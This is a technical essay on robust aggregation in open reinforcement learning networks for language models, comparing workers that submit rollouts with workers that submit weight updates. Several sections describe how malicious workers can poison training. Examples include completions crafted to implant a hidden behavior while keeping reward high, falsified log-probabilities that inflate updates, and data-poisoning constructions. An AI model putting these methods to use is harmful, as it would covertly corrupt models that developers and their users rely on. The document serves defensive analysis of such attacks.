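# Submitting rollouts or submitting policy updates: robust aggregation in open reinforcement learning networks

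## What do workers send in each design, and who computes the gradient?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. For large language models, it usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. Developers use it most for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass unit tests. The model makes many attempts at these tasks, and someone then has to use the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior.

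Producing rollouts takes most of the time in a run, often more than 90 percent according to *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a company blog post by Miahi from July 2026. The machines that produce them don't need fast links to one another. Open reinforcement learning networks take advantage of this by letting anyone with suitable hardware contribute computation, often for payment, though nobody vouches for the contributors.

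These contributors are called workers. Under rollout submission, a worker sends back its scored attempts, and a trainer uses them to compute and apply a change to the model's weights. Under update submission, each worker computes a change on its own machine and sends it to a server, which combines the changes from many workers into one. Either kind of network may also have validators, who check what the workers send.

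### From a scored attempt to a gradient

A rollout, called a trajectory in the older literature, is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, it consists of a prompt, the completion the model generated, and a reward, which is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call the model in this role the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

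The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the standard expression:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau \mid \theta)\,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward, and p(τ | θ) for the probability that a policy with those weights produces that rollout. The term ∇ log p(τ | θ) points in the direction in which changing the weights increases that probability fastest, and the reward scales this term. The trainer can't compute the expectation exactly, so it samples a batch of rollouts, averages the expression over them, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of that average.

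Work on reasoning models mostly uses a refinement called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe as the dominant algorithm for training them. The policy answers each prompt several times. Those completions form a group, and GRPO scores each of them against the others. If completion i earned reward r_i, its advantage is

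$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and four completions end in 102, 96, 112 and 107. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct completion gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Had two of the four been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a success counts for more when its neighbors fail. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group has nothing to teach.

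The gradient then follows. Leaving out the clipping of large changes and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the expression that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives for one group comes to

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

with q the prompt, o_i the i-th completion, |o_i| its length in tokens, and π_θ the probability that the policy assigns to the next token. A single number, A_i, multiplies every token in the completion. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, identify this as the root of the attacks they study: a stray remark in a correct solution gets the same push as the arithmetic.

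Everything on the right-hand side comes from the rollouts or the weights, so anyone who holds both can compute g. The difference between the two designs is whether the worker or the trainer computes it.

### A round of rollout submission

The trainer starts a round by publishing the current weights. Each worker downloads them, takes its prompts, and generates a group of completions for each prompt. It then uploads the text, the rewards, and any evidence the network requires to show that the assigned model produced the text. Validators inspect some or all of the uploads. The trainer discards rollouts that fail inspection, and usually also those that provide little training signal, such as groups with identical rewards. It computes the advantages and the gradient from the remaining rollouts, updates the weights, and publishes them. Because the trainer computes the gradient itself, workers can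 influence the model only through the rollouts they upload.

In practice, the trainer updates the weights on earlier rollouts while workers generate new ones, so a rollout may come from weights that are one or more versions old. A common correction multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it, and limits the effect of extreme ratios. The trainer can also reject rollouts that are too old. In Miahi's run, 14 Macs in four countries sent rollouts to one datacenter GPU, and the trainer rejected any that were more than three versions behind. The run is a clear recent example of the pipeline, though Miahi's post describes no defenses against dishonest workers.

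Two often-discussed open networks use this layout. Prime Intellect, a company building tools for decentralized training, launched INTELLECT-2 in April 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) call it the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run of a 32-billion-parameter language model in *INTELLECT-2*. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes Grail, a smaller system that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors. According to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, Covenant AI, the laboratory behind Grail and related projects, left Bittensor in April 2026, so *grail-v0* is best read as a description of a design, not as evidence that the service is still running.

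Rollout submission can also work without a central trainer. Blagoev and colleagues describe networks in which every node keeps its own model, broadcasts its completions as plain text, scores everyone's completions locally and computes its own gradient from the pooled set. They distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In the vertical arrangement, a node picks its own prompts and writes the entire group of completions for each. In the horizontal arrangement, all nodes answer the same prompts and each contributes part of every group. A dishonest node in a vertical network therefore controls all the completions that are compared to set its advantages, while in a horizontal network its completions are also compared with those of honest nodes.

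Gensyn's *RL Swarm* is a public peer-to-peer network for reinforcement learning that anyone can join from a laptop or a rented GPU. In its newer environment, CodeZero, models propose, solve and evaluate coding problems. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) reported that the network was live in May 2026, but this is weak evidence because it is an infrastructure vendor's blog post.

### A round of update submission

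This round also begins with the server broadcasting weights and workers generating rollouts. Each worker then computes the gradient from its rollouts and sends only the gradient, a list with one number for every weight in the model. The server combines the gradients with an aggregation rule, uses the result to update the weights, and broadcasts them again. Fan and colleagues designed their algorithm, FedPG-BR, this way to protect privacy. Several hospitals, for example, might want to learn a treatment policy together without sharing patient records, and they can do so by sending gradients instead. The drawback is that the server has only the gradients to work with.

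For a language model those vectors are enormous. Miahi and Belilovsky put the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 gigabytes in standard 32-bit precision, too much for a home connection to send after each step. Workers can cut the traffic by training alone for a while. Each starts from the shared weights, takes H steps with its own optimizer, and sends the difference:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_{\text{after } H \text{ steps}}$$

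This difference is the pseudo-gradient. If a weight starts the round at 0.500 and is at 0.497 after eight local steps, its pseudo-gradient is 0.003. The server combines the workers' pseudo-gradients and uses the result to update the shared weights, as it would an ordinary gradient. Because the pseudo-gradient is start minus finish, the server subtracts it, whereas the trainer adds the policy gradient described above, which points toward higher reward. Δ is called a pseudo-gradient because it is the sum of several steps, each starting where the last one ended, rather than the gradient at any single setting of the weights.

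Miahi and Belilovsky believe that their February 2026 experiments are the first to show this kind of training working for the reinforcement learning of language models. Researchers in federated learning, where clients train on private data and share only updates, have also been moving toward this kind of training. *FedMOA* (2026), also from February, notes that earlier federated reinforcement learning was largely limited to small or linear models. *FGRPO* (2026) followed in June and *Fed-GRPO* (2026) in October, both with adaptive rules for combining clients' GRPO training. *Fed-GRPO* weights each client's update according to the spread of its rewards. This suits honest clients with uneven data but offers little defense against dishonest ones, since a client that holds the only copy of its rollouts could presumably report whatever spread earns it the most weight.

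All of these are research frameworks. No open reinforcement learning network that accepts updates from strangers appears to have run by October 2026, so evidence about update submission under attack comes from proofs and simulations. Large-scale open participation does exist in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant 72B, which about 20 peers trained without a whitelist. But pretraining has no rollouts, so the choice between the two designs does not arise there.

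### Five numbers, one of them wild

An ordinary server would average the updates. Suppose the model has a single weight and five workers each report how much to raise it. Four honest workers, whose rollouts differ by chance, report 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A fifth reports −49. The average is −9, so the server would lower the weight even though all four honest workers reported that it should go up.

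The four honest reports average 1.0. Including the fifth changes the mean to −45 / 5, or −9, so the model moves nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. An attacker who can guess that the honest reports add up to about 4 can also choose a target v and send 5v − 4, which brings the mean almost exactly to v. Adding more honest workers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number to compensate.

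A robust aggregation rule limits how much a minority of arbitrary reports can change the result. The simplest is the median, the middle of the five sorted values, which here is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −49 and 1.2 and gives (0.7 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 0.93.

Krum requires an assumed limit f on the number of bad reports among n. It scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors. With n = 5 and f = 1, the score uses the two nearest neighbors. The report 1.1 has neighbors at 1.0 and 1.2, each 0.1 away, so its score is 0.02. The reports 1.0 and 1.2 each score 0.05, 0.7 scores 0.25, and −49 scores nearly 5,000. Krum returns the report with the lowest score, 1.1, and discards the others, including the honest ones.

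All three answers are close to 1.0, but none of the rules has identified a liar. If −49 were replaced with 0.7, a value that an honest worker also sent, the median and the trimmed mean would be the same, so a liar gains nothing by exaggerating under these two rules. A lie within the range of honest reports can still affect the result, and a wider range leaves more room for one. That matters in reinforcement learning because, as Fan and colleagues stress, gradient estimates have high variance. The rules also fail when too many workers collude. Three of five can set the median to any value, and two extreme reports on the same side distort a trimmed mean that drops only one report from each end.

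Real updates have billions of coordinates. The usual median and trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, so they may produce a vector that no worker sent. Krum measures distances between whole vectors and returns one worker's vector unchanged. Rollouts are text, and five pieces of text have no median, so none of these methods applies to them directly.

### What the attacker knows and wants

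The standard assumption in this field is that some workers are malicious and collude. They know the learning algorithm, the filters and the reward function, and they may send anything, including honest work when that helps them. Computer scientists call such workers Byzantine. Fan and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine and that each of these can return any vector. The attackers in *Hail to the Thief* can also look up correct answers and worked solutions, which is realistic when the training problems come from public datasets. The trainer and the validators are honest in both designs, except where the text specifically discusses a dishonest one.

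Attackers have different aims. One may want to stop or slow the model's learning, as Fan and colleagues assume, and an operator can see the effect in the reward curve. Another may want to implant a behavior, such as importing a particular software library into the code the model writes. This attacker wants the reward to stay high so that nobody has a reason to investigate. A third may want to collect payment without doing the work. Jaghouar and colleagues note that long completions cost more to generate, so a paid worker gains by cutting them short. Passing off a cheaper model as the assigned one also saves money. This worker may have no interest in the model, and any damage to it is a by-product.

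The letter α denotes the share of workers that are malicious, and ε the share of rollouts that are corrupted. The two are equal only when all workers contribute equally, and workers in open networks don't. Templar Research reports that the default software on one GPU produced about 128 rollouts in each six-minute window, while the most productive worker sent more than 7,000. If a network has one worker that productive and 19 running the default, and only the productive one is malicious, α is 5 percent and ε, before any filtering, is about 74 percent.

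## How far can one malicious worker move the policy?

A worker's share of the rollouts determines how often it influences the model, while the design determines how large each change can be and in which directions. If workers submit updates, a malicious one can send any list of numbers of the right length, so it can propose any change to the weights. If they submit rollouts, it can cause only the changes that the trainer's own formula produces from some piece of text, and the formula limits the size of each change. This narrower range of changes isn't necessarily safer, because researchers have proved that for some kinds of learning, an attacker who can only supply data can achieve the same result as one who can send arbitrary gradients.

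### Any vector, or only the gradient of some text

The server can't tell from a list of numbers whether the sender computed it from a real rollout. With plain averaging, one extreme report like the earlier −49 can therefore set the result. The server can limit the size of such reports with a norm cap, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed length, but the attacker can still choose the update's direction.

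Suppose 20 workers each send an update of length 1, the maximum, and the server averages them. Honest updates are noisy, so suppose that only a tenth of each one's length lies along the true gradient and the rest cancels out. The 19 honest workers then move the average 0.095 in the right direction. The malicious worker can move it 0.05 in any direction, and if it picks the opposite one, it cancels more than half of the progress. It could also pick a direction unrelated to the task and send the same vector every round. Its updates would then accumulate, because the honest updates mostly average out in that direction and don't counteract them.

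A worker that has to send data has fewer options than one that sends updates. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes the difference for image classifiers as three nested sets. The largest contains every vector, the next contains the gradients that some input would produce, and the smallest contains the gradients that some valid input would produce, such as an image with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each image in the paper has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than most networks have weights, so a single image can't reproduce every possible gradient.

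Text is in theory even more restricted. A completion is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so for given weights and a given prompt only finitely many gradients exist. But 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions make 10^5000 completions, and a worker that submits many of them gets a weighted average of their gradients. These averages cover much of the space between the individual gradients. Because nobody can list everything a worker could reach, it's more useful to ask how large a change to the policy the trainer's formula can produce.

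### The push from one token

Just before choosing a token, a language model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training on a token o changes its log-probability, and the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the logits is simple. The entry for o is 1 − π_o, where π_o is the probability the model gave to o, and the entry for every other token k is −π_k. Its squared length is

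$$\|\nabla_z \log \pi_o\|^2 = (1-\pi_o)^2 + \sum_{k \neq o} \pi_k^2 \;\le\; 2(1-\pi_o)^2 \;\le\; 2$$

with z for the logits. The middle step works because the other probabilities add up to 1 − π_o, and the squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. So the gradient for one token has length at most √2, about 1.41, whatever the token is. If the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the completion contains the third, the gradient is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), which has length 1.16.

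The limit falls as the token's probability, π_o, rises. A token with probability 0.9 can push with a strength of at most 0.14, while one with probability 0.001 can come close to the maximum of 1.41. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) proves a related limit for the internal activations at every layer. In its measurements, the size of the gradient over all the model's weights was also roughly proportional to 1 − π_o.

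This suits an attacker who wants to teach the model a phrase it would never write, because every improbable token in the phrase starts with nearly the largest push available. The push shrinks as the phrase becomes more probable. A vector that a worker makes up doesn't have to shrink as the model learns.

Surprising tokens are dangerous mainly because a malicious worker can make them appear often. When the policy generates the text, a token with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand samples, so its large push is rare. A worker that writes the text itself can put the token in every completion. No single push exceeds √2, but the average no longer estimates the policy gradient, because the tokens weren't sampled from the policy. To catch this, networks use model-consistency checks, which test whether a rollout came from the assigned checkpoint.

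### The push from one group

The trainer multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage of its completion. Let p be the fraction of a group that earns a reward of 1, with the rest earning 0. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the two possible advantages:

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

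If one completion out of G succeeds, p is 1/G and the successful completion's advantage is √(G − 1). This is 1.73 for a group of four, as in the 17 × 6 example, and 3.32 for a group of 12. Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which is larger by a factor of √(G/(G − 1)) (*SPPO*, 2026). This reduces the advantage in the group of 12 to 3.18.

When the trainer divides by the ordinary standard deviation, a completion's normalized reward cannot exceed √(G − 1), however large its raw reward. Suppose one reward is d above the mean. The deviations of the other G − 1 rewards must then sum to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The variance is therefore at least d²/(G − 1), so d is at most √(G − 1) standard deviations. In a group of 12, even a completion with a raw reward of a million would get a normalized reward of at most 3.32.

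An attacker can submit the same poisoned completion several times. Each copy then gets a smaller advantage, but there are more of them. If a fraction p of the group is poisoned and rewarded while everything else fails, the copies' total weight is p times A⁺, which is √(p(1 − p)). For a group of 12:

| Poisoned completions | Advantage of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
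| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect of the poisoned completions is largest when they make up half of the group, but a single one in a group of 12 has more than half of that maximum effect. Poisoning all 12 has no effect because all the rewards are then equal. Blagoev and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker in a vertical network, where one node writes the whole group, fill half of it with poison and the other half with gibberish that is sure to fail.

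In a horizontal network, the poison carries less weight when more honest completions succeed. Suppose the attacker contributes three of the 12 completions and all three earn the reward. If the nine honest completions fail, the poison has a total weight of 0.43. The weight drops to 0.25 if three of them succeed, 0.14 if six succeed, and zero if all nine succeed. The attack is therefore strongest on hard prompts and early in training, although Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the effect is still strong when honest completions earn an average reward of 0.4.

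The gibberish half of a vertical group could do more than pad the group. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with 0/1 rewards the GRPO gradient, averaged over the rollouts, comes to

$$g = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(m_S - m_F\right)$$

where m_S is the average gradient of the successful completions and m_F that of the failed ones. The gradient moves the model toward the text in the successes and away from the text in the failures. A worker that wants to suppress a habit can therefore put it into completions that fail. It might copy a careful solution and change only the final answer. Every token in the solution then gets a negative push, including all the correct steps.

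Together, these facts limit the gradient from a whole group. The advantages in a group have an average square of exactly 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1. Let M be the largest factor by which backpropagation from the logits to the weights can multiply a gradient's length. If the trainer averages over each completion's tokens, as in the GRPO formula, no group can contribute a gradient longer than √2 × M, whatever text it contains. In a batch of 32 groups, a worker that controls one group contributes at most √2 × M / 32.

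Even under this limit, an attacker's group can have much more than a thirty-second of the influence on the actual step. Honest groups usually stay far below the limit because their completions push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can write completions that all push the same way.

### What loosens these limits

M is the least certain part of that calculation. It depends on the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each logit responds to each weight, which changes with the weights and the text so far. A tiny change to the weights can shift the logits a lot in one context and barely move them in another. The attacker has the published weights, so it can look for contexts where the response is strong. A trainer can limit the damage by clipping the length of the combined gradient, but the attacker's contribution remains the same proportion of it.

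The way the trainer averages over tokens also matters. The GRPO formula divides by each completion's length, so a long completion counts as much as a short one. Some trainers instead use token-level normalization, which gives equal weight to every token in the group or batch. In a group with 11 failed completions of 500 tokens and one successful completion of 8,000, the successful one has a twelfth of the weight under the GRPO formula and 59 percent under token-level normalization. Multiplying these weights by its advantage of 3.32 gives 0.28 and 1.97, a roughly sevenfold increase. Under token-level normalization, the group as a whole can exceed the √2 × M limit.

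Longer responses can also make an otherwise safe learning rate unsafe. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, derives a safe step size that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the maximum response length. It also constructs a case in which a larger step makes training fail. By this reasoning, a worker that taught the model to write longer responses could bring a run closer to failure without changing the learning rate. A strict token limit prevents most of this.

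If the trainer accepts the rewards that workers report, dividing by the standard deviation still keeps each advantage below √(G − 1). But the attacker can choose which text counts as a success and no longer has to solve the problem. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a false reward of 1,000 pushes the policy about 1,000 times as hard as a reward of 1.

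Trusting the reported log-probabilities can be worse. To correct for rollouts from older weights, the trainer uses the ratio of a token's current probability to the probability the worker reported. Suppose a token's probability was 0.5 when the worker generated it and is still 0.5, so the ratio should be 1. A worker that reports 0.001 raises the ratio to 500. The usual clipping rule, which GRPO inherits from PPO, takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. For a positive advantage, this limits the ratio to something like 1.2. For a negative advantage, the unclipped term is smaller because it is more negative, so the ratio stays at 500. An advantage of −0.58 then becomes an effective −290 on that token.

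A false report of this kind is probably easiest to hide on rare tokens, where even correctly computed ratios vary most, according to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026). In the paper's GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, low-probability tokens also produced by far the largest gradients as long as the rollouts were fresh. The trainer published the checkpoint, so it can remedy this by computing the probabilities itself, which requires running the model once over each completion.

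So the limits hold for a trainer that recomputes rewards and probabilities, normalizes within each group and by length, and enforces a token limit. They limit how far each push can move the policy, but they do much less to limit where a long series of small pushes can take it.

### A proof that data can do what gradients do

An attacker may not need a very large gradient in any round if it can supply data that keeps pulling the model toward the attacker's target. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that this always works in one setting.

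The setting is personalized federated learning. Each user trains a local model on its own data, and a server maintains a global model. Each local model is tied to the global one by a penalty that grows with the distance between them. In each round, users report the gradient of their penalty with respect to the global model, and the server updates the global model using the sum of these gradients. A gradient attacker fabricates the gradients it reports, while a data poisoner fabricates its dataset and then follows the protocol exactly.

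The theorem concerns an attacker with a target, some particular model that it wants the global model to become. If a gradient attack can take the global model to the target, then some dataset can take it as close to the target as the attacker likes, and the reverse is also true. The proof needs several conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex, which means that it has a single valley with no local dips to get stuck in.
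- The learning rate is constant, and the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- The penalty is the distance between the models, its square, or a smoothed version of the distance.
- Learning is locally PAC*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores computing costs. An honest user that supplies enough data almost certainly ends up with a local model as close as desired to the one it prefers, whatever data the others supply.

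Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. The condition guarantees that honest users can get the local model they prefer by supplying enough data. It also lets an attacker choose the local model that would do the most damage and then supply the data that produces it.

The construction has three steps, illustrated here with models that consist of one number. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the penalty is the squared distance, which makes the global model the average of the local ones. The attacker wants the global model at 1. It first works out the gradient that would keep the global model at 1 despite the other ten users. Next, it finds the local model that would produce this gradient if the attacker reported honestly. That model is 11, since (10 × 0 + 11) / 11 = 1. Finally, it labels data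 as a model at 11 would and trains honestly on that data, which brings its local model to 11 and the global model to 1.

In practice, the attacker estimates the gradient by taking the global model's change in the last round, subtracting its own contribution, and assuming that the other workers will send the same thing again. It needs to know only the learning rates, the last two global models and its target.

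Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker's target was a model that classifies every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on around to 9. With the squared penalty, the gradient attack succeeded. The data-only version also achieved the complete relabeling, with 2,000 made-up images against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker chose images near the target model's boundaries between digits, since those reveal most about where the boundaries lie. Many of these images had pixel values outside the valid range. An attack restricted to valid values also worked but needed far more images.

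Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance puts a fixed limit on the length of the gradient any user can report. This limit was enough to stop the gradient attack in that experiment, where one attacker faced ten honest users with similar data.

Earlier work had shown that no learning rule can fully protect users who disagree with one another, and Farhadkhani and colleagues also use their theorem to convert this result into a limit for poisoned data. If F of N users are malicious, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement among honest users. With two attackers among ten users, the limit is a quarter of that disagreement. If half or more of the users are malicious, no guarantee is possible.

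Neural networks mostly fall outside the theorem, as the paper notes. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not what the network computes, so the data don't determine a unique model. The argument still applies to the last layer if all earlier layers stay fixed and the attacker can find an input for any internal representation it wants to produce.

### The same attack on neural networks

Bouaziz and colleagues studied the case the proof leaves out. They gave the attacker the same advantages it would have in a gradient attack, including the current weights, knowledge of the optimizer, and a chance to prepare new poison at every step. It couldn't see the honest batch but had similar data. At each step, the attacker computed a malicious gradient, then adjusted a set of images, within legal pixel values, until their average gradient matched it as closely as possible. They tested this attack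 on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, mostly with a small convolutional network.

The most effective attack they converted, Little Is Enough, shifts each coordinate of the average honest gradient by a multiple of the spread among honest gradients. The multiple is chosen so that the result looks like an honest gradient that happened to be noisy. When 1 percent of images were poisoned, three of four runs using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and plain averaging diverged. The attack also worked against Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring vectors. Poisoning 5 percent of images drastically reduced the model's accuracy, even though Multi-Krum was set to tolerate 10 percent bad inputs.

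The results with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the combined gradient before applying it, are more relevant to language models and give the clearest direct comparison between sending gradients and sending data. When the attacker sent gradients directly, controlling 1 percent of the batch was enough to reduce the best validation accuracy to about 10 percent, the level of random guessing among ten classes. When it sent images built from the same attacks, accuracy stayed at about 66 percent, against 67.1 percent with no attack. Even with 20 percent of the batch poisoned, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, although the model took 17 to 34 epochs (passes through the data) to reach that level instead of four.

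The attack also weakened as the limits on poisoned images tightened. It did the most damage when pixel values were unrestricted, less when they had to be valid, and the least when every poisoned image had to be close to a real one. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisoned data can cause the same range of harm as malicious gradients but succeeds less often. For language models, I'd put more weight on the lower success rate, since the total collapses in their experiments occurred with SGD.

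A malicious worker may also want to change the model's behavior without making it collapse. Blagoev and colleagues trained with Adam too, and their poisoned text still taught the model new behavior while earning full reward.

### Lies of limited size

Robust aggregation rules are built for attackers who can send anything. If attackers can only send gradients of limited size, the rules may do more harm than good. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study workers that follow the protocol exactly but train on falsely labeled data. For a simple classifier that turns scores into probabilities, they show that a false label can't make an example's gradient longer than twice the length of its features. As with the √2 limit, the label changes which entry of the label vector is 1, but each entry's difference from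 the predicted probability stays between −1 and 1.

Whether plain averaging or a robust rule does better depends on two distances. D is the furthest that a poisoned worker's gradient can lie from the average honest gradient, and ξ is the furthest that an honest worker's gradient can lie from it. With plain averaging, the error that remains after long training grows as α²D², where α is the share of poisoned workers. With a robust rule, the error depends on ξ instead, because an unusual honest gradient can look like a poisoned one, so the rule loses some honest information. No rule that treats workers alike can reduce the error below the order of α² times the smaller of D² and ξ².

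When honest workers have very different data, ξ is about as large as D, and plain averaging matches this lower limit for any α. The trimmed mean's error bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2α)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of workers are poisoned and 25 when 40% are, and grows without limit as α approaches one half.

Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten workers, one of them poisoned. When each worker had images of only one class, plain averaging gave the best accuracy of all the rules, though it fell short of training without an attack. This advantage disappeared when the images were distributed at random, and averaging was visibly worse than the robust rules in that setting with the simple classifier on MNIST.

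This matters for rollout submission because a trainer normally averages over rollouts, which looks reckless from the point of view of robust statistics. The paper shows that averaging can be reasonable when a malicious worker can distort its contribution only by a limited amount and honest contributions differ a lot. Honest contributions may not differ that much in an open reinforcement learning network. In a horizontal network, everyone answers the same prompts with the same weights, so honest workers differ mostly by chance, and averaging had no advantage in that case. Workers in a vertical network choose their own prompts and may differ much more. The attackers in the paper also change only labels, while a worker that submits rollouts can write the whole text.

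### Which premises survive the trainer's checks?

None of these three papers studies reinforcement learning, so applying their results to rollout submission requires inference. In the usual data poisoning attack, the attacker chooses both the inputs and their labels. If a trainer chooses the prompts and recomputes every reward, a malicious worker controls neither. If the trainer also checks that each completion came from the assigned model, the worker is limited in what completions it can submit.

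If workers can't choose the prompts, an attacker can't ask unusual questions. The attacks by Farhadkhani and colleagues depend on such questions. Their attack on the digit classifier uses images near a boundary. For linear regression, they show that a single data point is enough for an attack, but its question has to grow with the number of users and its answer with the square of that number.

Recomputing the rewards rules out the digit attack. A completion that reads a 0 as a 1 would get zero reward. If anything else in its group succeeded, its advantage would be negative, and the trainer would push the model away from the wrong answer. A worker can still do harm by spoiling the last line of good solutions so that they fail, but it can't teach the model to give wrong answers simply by submitting them.

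The check on the source model would restrict a malicious worker the most, but it is also the hardest to carry out. If it worked perfectly, the worker could no longer write its own text and could only choose which honestly generated completions to send, for example the longest of 80. If the trainer also fixed the random seed, the worker would lose that choice too.

The mathematical conditions of the equivalence theorem also fail. A language model's loss isn't convex. Rollout submission with a central trainer has no local models, so nothing corresponds to the local model at 11, and a quota on rollouts would keep a worker from supplying as much data as it needs. The theorem also describes where training ends up on a fixed dataset, whereas a policy generates new rollouts every round, so the honest rollouts change as the policy does.

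The premises of Bouaziz and colleagues fit open reinforcement learning networks better. They assume an attacker that sees the current weights and can prepare new poison at every step. Every worker in an open network can do both, though critics of data poisoning research often find that assumption unrealistic. The attacker can also generate honest rollouts and use them to estimate what the other workers will send. However, the published search changes pixel values in small steps, and tokens have no intermediate values. It also takes a lot of computation, even for small image networks. The published method doesn't convert a malicious gradient into text, but these obstacles don't prove that it can't be done.

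How much these checks protect the trainer depends on what the attacker wants. The theorem lets the attacker pick any target, including a model that gets everything wrong, and recomputing rewards rules out most such targets. But a policy that solves every problem correctly and also imports the attacker's library whenever it writes code earns full reward on any prompt the trainer might choose. Fixing the prompts and recomputing the rewards don't hinder an attacker with this target, so of the three checks, only the one on the source model can.

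## What can be checked on a rollout that cannot be checked on an update?

A validator that receives a rollout can confirm that the worker answered the right prompt, rescore the answer, and run the assigned model over the text, all without generating the text again, which is the slow part of the work. An update contains only the result of training, so to check that the training was honest, a validator has to repeat it, test the update, or compare the update with something it already trusts.

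### Format, prompt and reward

The simplest check is whether the trainer can read the file. Jaghouar and colleagues rejected INTELLECT-2 uploads whose format would have crashed the trainer. Grail's validators also confirm that the token IDs match the model's tokenizer.

The next check is on the prompt. A worker that picks its own could stick to easy problems or resubmit ones it has already solved. INTELLECT-2 prevented this by drawing each worker's prompts with a random number generator that starts from

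$$\text{seed} = \text{worker's address} \times \text{training step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}$$

A validator knows all three numbers, so it can repeat the draw and check whether the prompts match. A worker can't get new prompts by discarding a batch, because the count goes up only when the worker submits something. A worker could presumably still skip a step if it disliked the prompts.

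A reward is easy to recompute when a program determines it, and Grail's validators do so for the rollouts they sample. INTELLECT-2 seems to have been less strict. Jaghouar and colleagues list only a check that reported rewards and advantages fall within set bounds, and workers ran the generated code on their own machines. Unless someone reran the unit tests, a worker could have claimed a reward of 1 for code that failed them.

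Some rewards come from a second neural network, called a reward model, which its owner may keep private. In *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the owner attaches a cryptographic proof that a registered reward model produced the score. With reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate and 2 to 5 seconds to verify. INTELLECT-2 collected 4,096 completions per rollout step, so even at 50 seconds each, the proofs for one step would take about 57 hours to generate on a single machine. The method suits payment disputes better than training. A trainer that has the reward model can rerun it instead of relying on a proof.

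### Why checking a text costs less than generating it

The remaining checks test whether the assigned model produced the text. They require one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the tokens without training.

A validator can check a completion faster than a model can generate it. A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, and the GPU reads all of the model's weights from memory for every new token. INTELLECT-2's weights took up 62 gigabytes, so generating a 1,000-token completion moves about 62 terabytes. A validator already has the finished text, so it can process all 1,000 tokens at once and read the weights only once. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but generation spends much of its time waiting for memory (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025, *TOPLOC*).

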